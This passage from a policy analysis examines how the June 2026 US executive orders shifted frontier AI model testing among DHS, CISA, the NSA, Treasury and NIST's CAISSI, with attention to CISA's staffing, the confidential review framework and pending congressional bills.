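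DualChem resembles the question sets that CWMD recommended in 2024. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject, but did not say whether DHS had any part in the choice. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* says that CAISI's chemistry and biology team works with "subject matter experts within government," but does not identify them.

DHS could plausibly have done more than these sources show. According to NIST's March slides, one of the taskforce's three goals was to distribute findings to national security agencies for their own use. The slides also describe agreements under which CAISI and developers share test results confidentially. A DHS specialist's comments on a biological test would probably go only to those agencies, CAISI and the developers.

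Since the summer of 2026, even unclassified results have been harder to find. The center had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and in August members of Congress began asking why. The halt must have come after mid-June, because NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* links to an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. The center's budget may also limit its output. ABC News put the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

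## The June 2026 orders and the dispute over CISA's role

In June 2026, President Trump gave DHS a larger formal role in testing AI models for hacking ability and ended its duties on chemical and biological tests. The cyber work went to CISA, which had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. In August, the White House said it had finished a framework for the testing, but it kept the framework private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work CISA does.

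### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos in April partly motivated the order, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The model, which Anthropic first offered as Claude Mythos Preview, could find security flaws in software, so it could help a hospital repair its systems or help an attacker break into them.

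The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, makes the Treasury Department, the NSA (for the Defense Department) and CISA (for DHS) jointly responsible for the testing arrangements. They had until August 1 to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities," and a model that passes a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting the CISA director, the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and defense officials. CISA helps build the test but only advises on the threshold.

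Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," which the government helps choose. Those partners get the model before the public does, so officials could see it well before its general release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licensing system.

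NIST, which had led unclassified testing under NSM-25, is only consulted on the benchmark and the framework. It isn't among the offices that the NSA director must consult about the threshold.

The order is vague about which agency does what. It gives all three agencies responsibility for both the benchmark and the framework through which companies disclose their models. But *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, describes the NSA as the lead agency on the benchmark and Treasury as the lead on the framework. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear who should do the technical work of building a benchmark, and with what resources.

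#### CISA's other tasks

Trump gave CISA until July 2 to issue guidance and binding operational directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian federal agencies. Both were meant to speed up the defense of federal networks, expand programs that use AI for defense, and make security tools easier to get. The tools could include covered frontier models "where appropriate" and were intended for users including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. CISA cannot issue binding directives to rural hospitals, so it would have to reach them through guidance and services.

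Treasury was to set up a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities by the same date, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director. AI models can find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several organizations may be scanning the same software. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws were real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. Companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily.

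Putting Treasury in charge was a loss for CISA. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, which described a draft of the order, called the plan a shift away from CISA's central role in identifying exploitable flaws and warning people about them. Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

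### NSPM-11 and the end of NSM-25

On June 5, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance, which ended DHS's duties to help write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests and to advise the agencies involved.

NSPM-11 is mainly about how military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. It gives DHS two coordinating tasks, both due within 120 days, or by October 3:

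- Under section 5(b), the Office of Personnel Management works with DHS to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems.
- Under section 5(e), intelligence and defense officials work with DHS, Energy and Treasury on a strategy for managing AI risks and on baseline security practices for national security agencies.

The memorandum gives DHS no named role in testing. The NSA and the director of national intelligence write standard test methods. Along with Defense and Energy, they also develop partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint red-teaming. The memorandum isn't addressed to Commerce.

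Two former national security officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assessed the change for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen writes that Biden had routed frontier testing through NIST, while Trump "brings testing in-house." Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the policies that affect national security agencies.

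Nguyen's description is accurate for AI that the government buys. An army commander needs to know whether a system works reliably and stays under control. But much of the testing under NSM-25 was meant to find out what a stranger could do with a model after its release. NSPM-11 has no public replacement for that work, and Executive Order 14409 replaces only the cyber part.

| Subject | NSM-25, October 2024 | Public texts of June 2026 |
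| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber tests of frontier models | AISI led unclassified tests and the NSA developed classified ones; CISA applied AISI's guidance to infrastructure | CISA, the NSA and Treasury build a classified benchmark; the NSA director sets the threshold |
| Chemical and biological tests | AISI led unclassified tests; DHS helped plan classified ones and advised on them | No assignment |
| NIST's position | Led unclassified testing and was the main contact for developers | Consulted on the cyber benchmark and framework |
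| Other DHS work | Biosecurity tools, AI research and security guidance | Directives to agencies, the vulnerability clearinghouse, the expert reserve and the security strategy |

The right-hand column may be incomplete. In section 3(d), Trump promised a classified annex by September 3, and that annex could assign the chemical and biological work to DHS or another agency. DHS could also keep advising on such tests voluntarily, but the public texts no longer require it to, and the office that wrote its 2024 report on AI and weapons has closed.

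### Whether CISA can do the work

CISA's critics had made most of their arguments before Trump signed the order. Axios reported that the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce to buyouts and budget cuts since the start of 2025. Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to $707 million more and as many as 766 full-time jobs, another quarter of the staff. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025 and the agency did not replace her. It also had no permanent director because the nominee, Sean Plankey, had withdrawn.

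CISA had lost more than a thousand staff, including experts in AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Brennan Center said that the administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials, and that the order did not explain how CISA or the NSA would find the staff and money for testing. A cyber benchmark needs specialists who can set realistic hacking tasks and judge whether a model's success would matter against a defended network.

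The response to Mythos gave critics a recent example. Other agencies got initial access to the model, but CISA did not. One of Axios's sources said Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, joined early White House calls with technology companies but had little influence on the process. Another described CISA as "at the table, not in the game." Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in President Obama's White House, said CISA would normally help policymakers understand the threat and the industry's response but now lacked "the bench strength."

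At a conference in June, soon after the signing, Andersen answered that anyone who searched the text for CISA's name would find it "all over that executive order," according to Cybersecurity Dive. He promised federal agencies access to an AI platform before the end of the week, with binding directives to follow soon. CISA would also help Treasury set up the clearinghouse, work with developers on securing their models, and help businesses and state governments manage their use of AI.

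Andersen is right about the text of the order, which mentions CISA in five passages. This is a good answer to Axios's sources, who complained before the final order came out that the White House had sidelined the agency. It doesn't answer the complaint about staff, because extra assignments make a staff shortage worse.

The plan to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles is a better response to that point. Axios mentioned the plan as a possible reversal, though 300 recruits would replace less than a third of those who had left. Some experts had also doubted CISA's effectiveness before the cuts, so restoring its old headcount might not be enough.

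Officials still appeared to see a use for CISA. Kelley (2026) reports in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that they considered having the agency scan federal networks with Mythos. Using a powerful model this way would be closer to CISA's ordinary job than measuring what such a model can do.

The other two agencies also have weaknesses. The Brennan Center argued that Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI. The NSA escaped steep cuts but had lost senior leaders in a political purge. It still looks best placed of the three to do the technical work, because NSM-25 had already directed it to develop classified cyber tests. Federal News Network's late-October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues more broadly that any collective action on AI has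 to include rebuilding the government's expertise.

### What the agencies delivered

Little public information was available on whether the agencies met their July deadlines. On July 9, a week after CISA's directives and Treasury's clearinghouse were due, the Congressional Research Service listed both tasks but did not report whether the agencies had completed them.

On August 3, a White House official said that the voluntary framework due in August "was complete by the deadline," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The official's statement did not cover the classified benchmark, so it is unclear whether CISA and its partners finished the benchmark on time.

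The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework.

Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- The framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not let the public download them.
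- During the 30-day review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release instead of early ones.
- Various officials carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

It is also unclear whether the framework covers only cyber risks. According to Axios, it covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose "national security risks," but defines neither term clearly. That wording could include help with biological weapons, an area in which DHS once had a role. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the framework applies to models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities, which is closer to the order.

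Campus Technology also reported on August 12 that the White House was still settling what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations. The deadline for a framework that CISA was supposed to help design had passed 11 days earlier. An article on the August meeting in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, named the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary as joint leaders of the work. It did not list DHS, even though the order had made DHS jointly responsible and had only required the others to consult Commerce.

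Commerce had already gone beyond its consulting role. In June, its export control bureau ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau apparently acted on a tip that adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. The Brennan Center pointed out that the agencies had not yet had time to set up the classified tests. The order showed that a department could restrict a model without waiting for the process in which CISA had a formal role.

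On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies would decide whether a model was a national security risk, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a concern among companies that those absent from the briefing might stay out of a voluntary review they knew little about. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, and on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who could read it.

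#### The AI information-sharing center

DHS has another AI security project that predates the June orders. In its summer 2025 AI strategy, the White House called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by DHS. Sectors such as water, finance and health care already have such centers, where owners and operators warn each other about attacks. The new one would give companies and agencies a formal way to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and incidents involving AI.

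In February 2026, Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said the plan was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still weighing how to divide the leadership between government and industry, and they wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had.

The center does not seem to have launched publicly. Treasury's clearinghouse has since made duplication a bigger problem, because both bodies would handle vulnerability reports from many of the same companies. Trump did not mention the center in Executive Order 14409.

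### The White House task force

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", separate from the TRAINS Taskforce, to deal with AI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission were to head it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group had adopted its charter by mid-October.

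Trump said the group would coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society. Working with infrastructure operators is CISA's job, but the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A month later, it was still missing from public discussions of the group. Experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with operators without CISA's help.

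CISA's contacts would be useful in the task force's work on the reporting of AI-powered attacks. At a meeting on November 12, members discussed how to get infrastructure providers to report such attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). A utility may hesitate to admit a break-in if the report could be used against it in court. Constantin notes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) that the existing law on sharing cyber threat information was due to expire in December.

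CISA is absent from public accounts of the work but may be contributing privately. A hidden role would do little to help operators, though, because they need to know whom to call after an attack.

### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

NIST's testing center, CAISSI, was also losing some of its independence. White House officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to an office there, two former government officials told the Associated Press in the November article carried by ABC News. The center had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next had resigned after a few months.

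Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to Trump could bring the center more prominence and money. Either outcome would affect DHS, because CAISSI is the main way DHS specialists could still comment on chemical and biological tests. The halt in the center's publications makes any such comments harder to see.

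In late November, NIST's page on CAISSI still named DHS among the agencies the center works with on evaluations, and still listed biosecurity and chemical weapons among the center's subjects. The cooperation may well have continued after NSM-25 ended, but the page is weak evidence of this because its wording closely follows the commerce secretary's June 2025 statement.

### The bills before Congress

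By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff, who had signed the August letter, proposed requiring approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

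The third proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Trahan argued in August that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). CISA is also a civilian agency, but Commerce already has CAISSI and its testing agreements with developers.

A regulator in Commerce could take over much of the NSA director's current authority to decide which models need special scrutiny. DHS would then probably return to something like its 2024 role, contributing its knowledge of threats to another department's tests. CISA would still work with infrastructure operators and have the power to issue directives to civilian agencies, as it did before the June orders.
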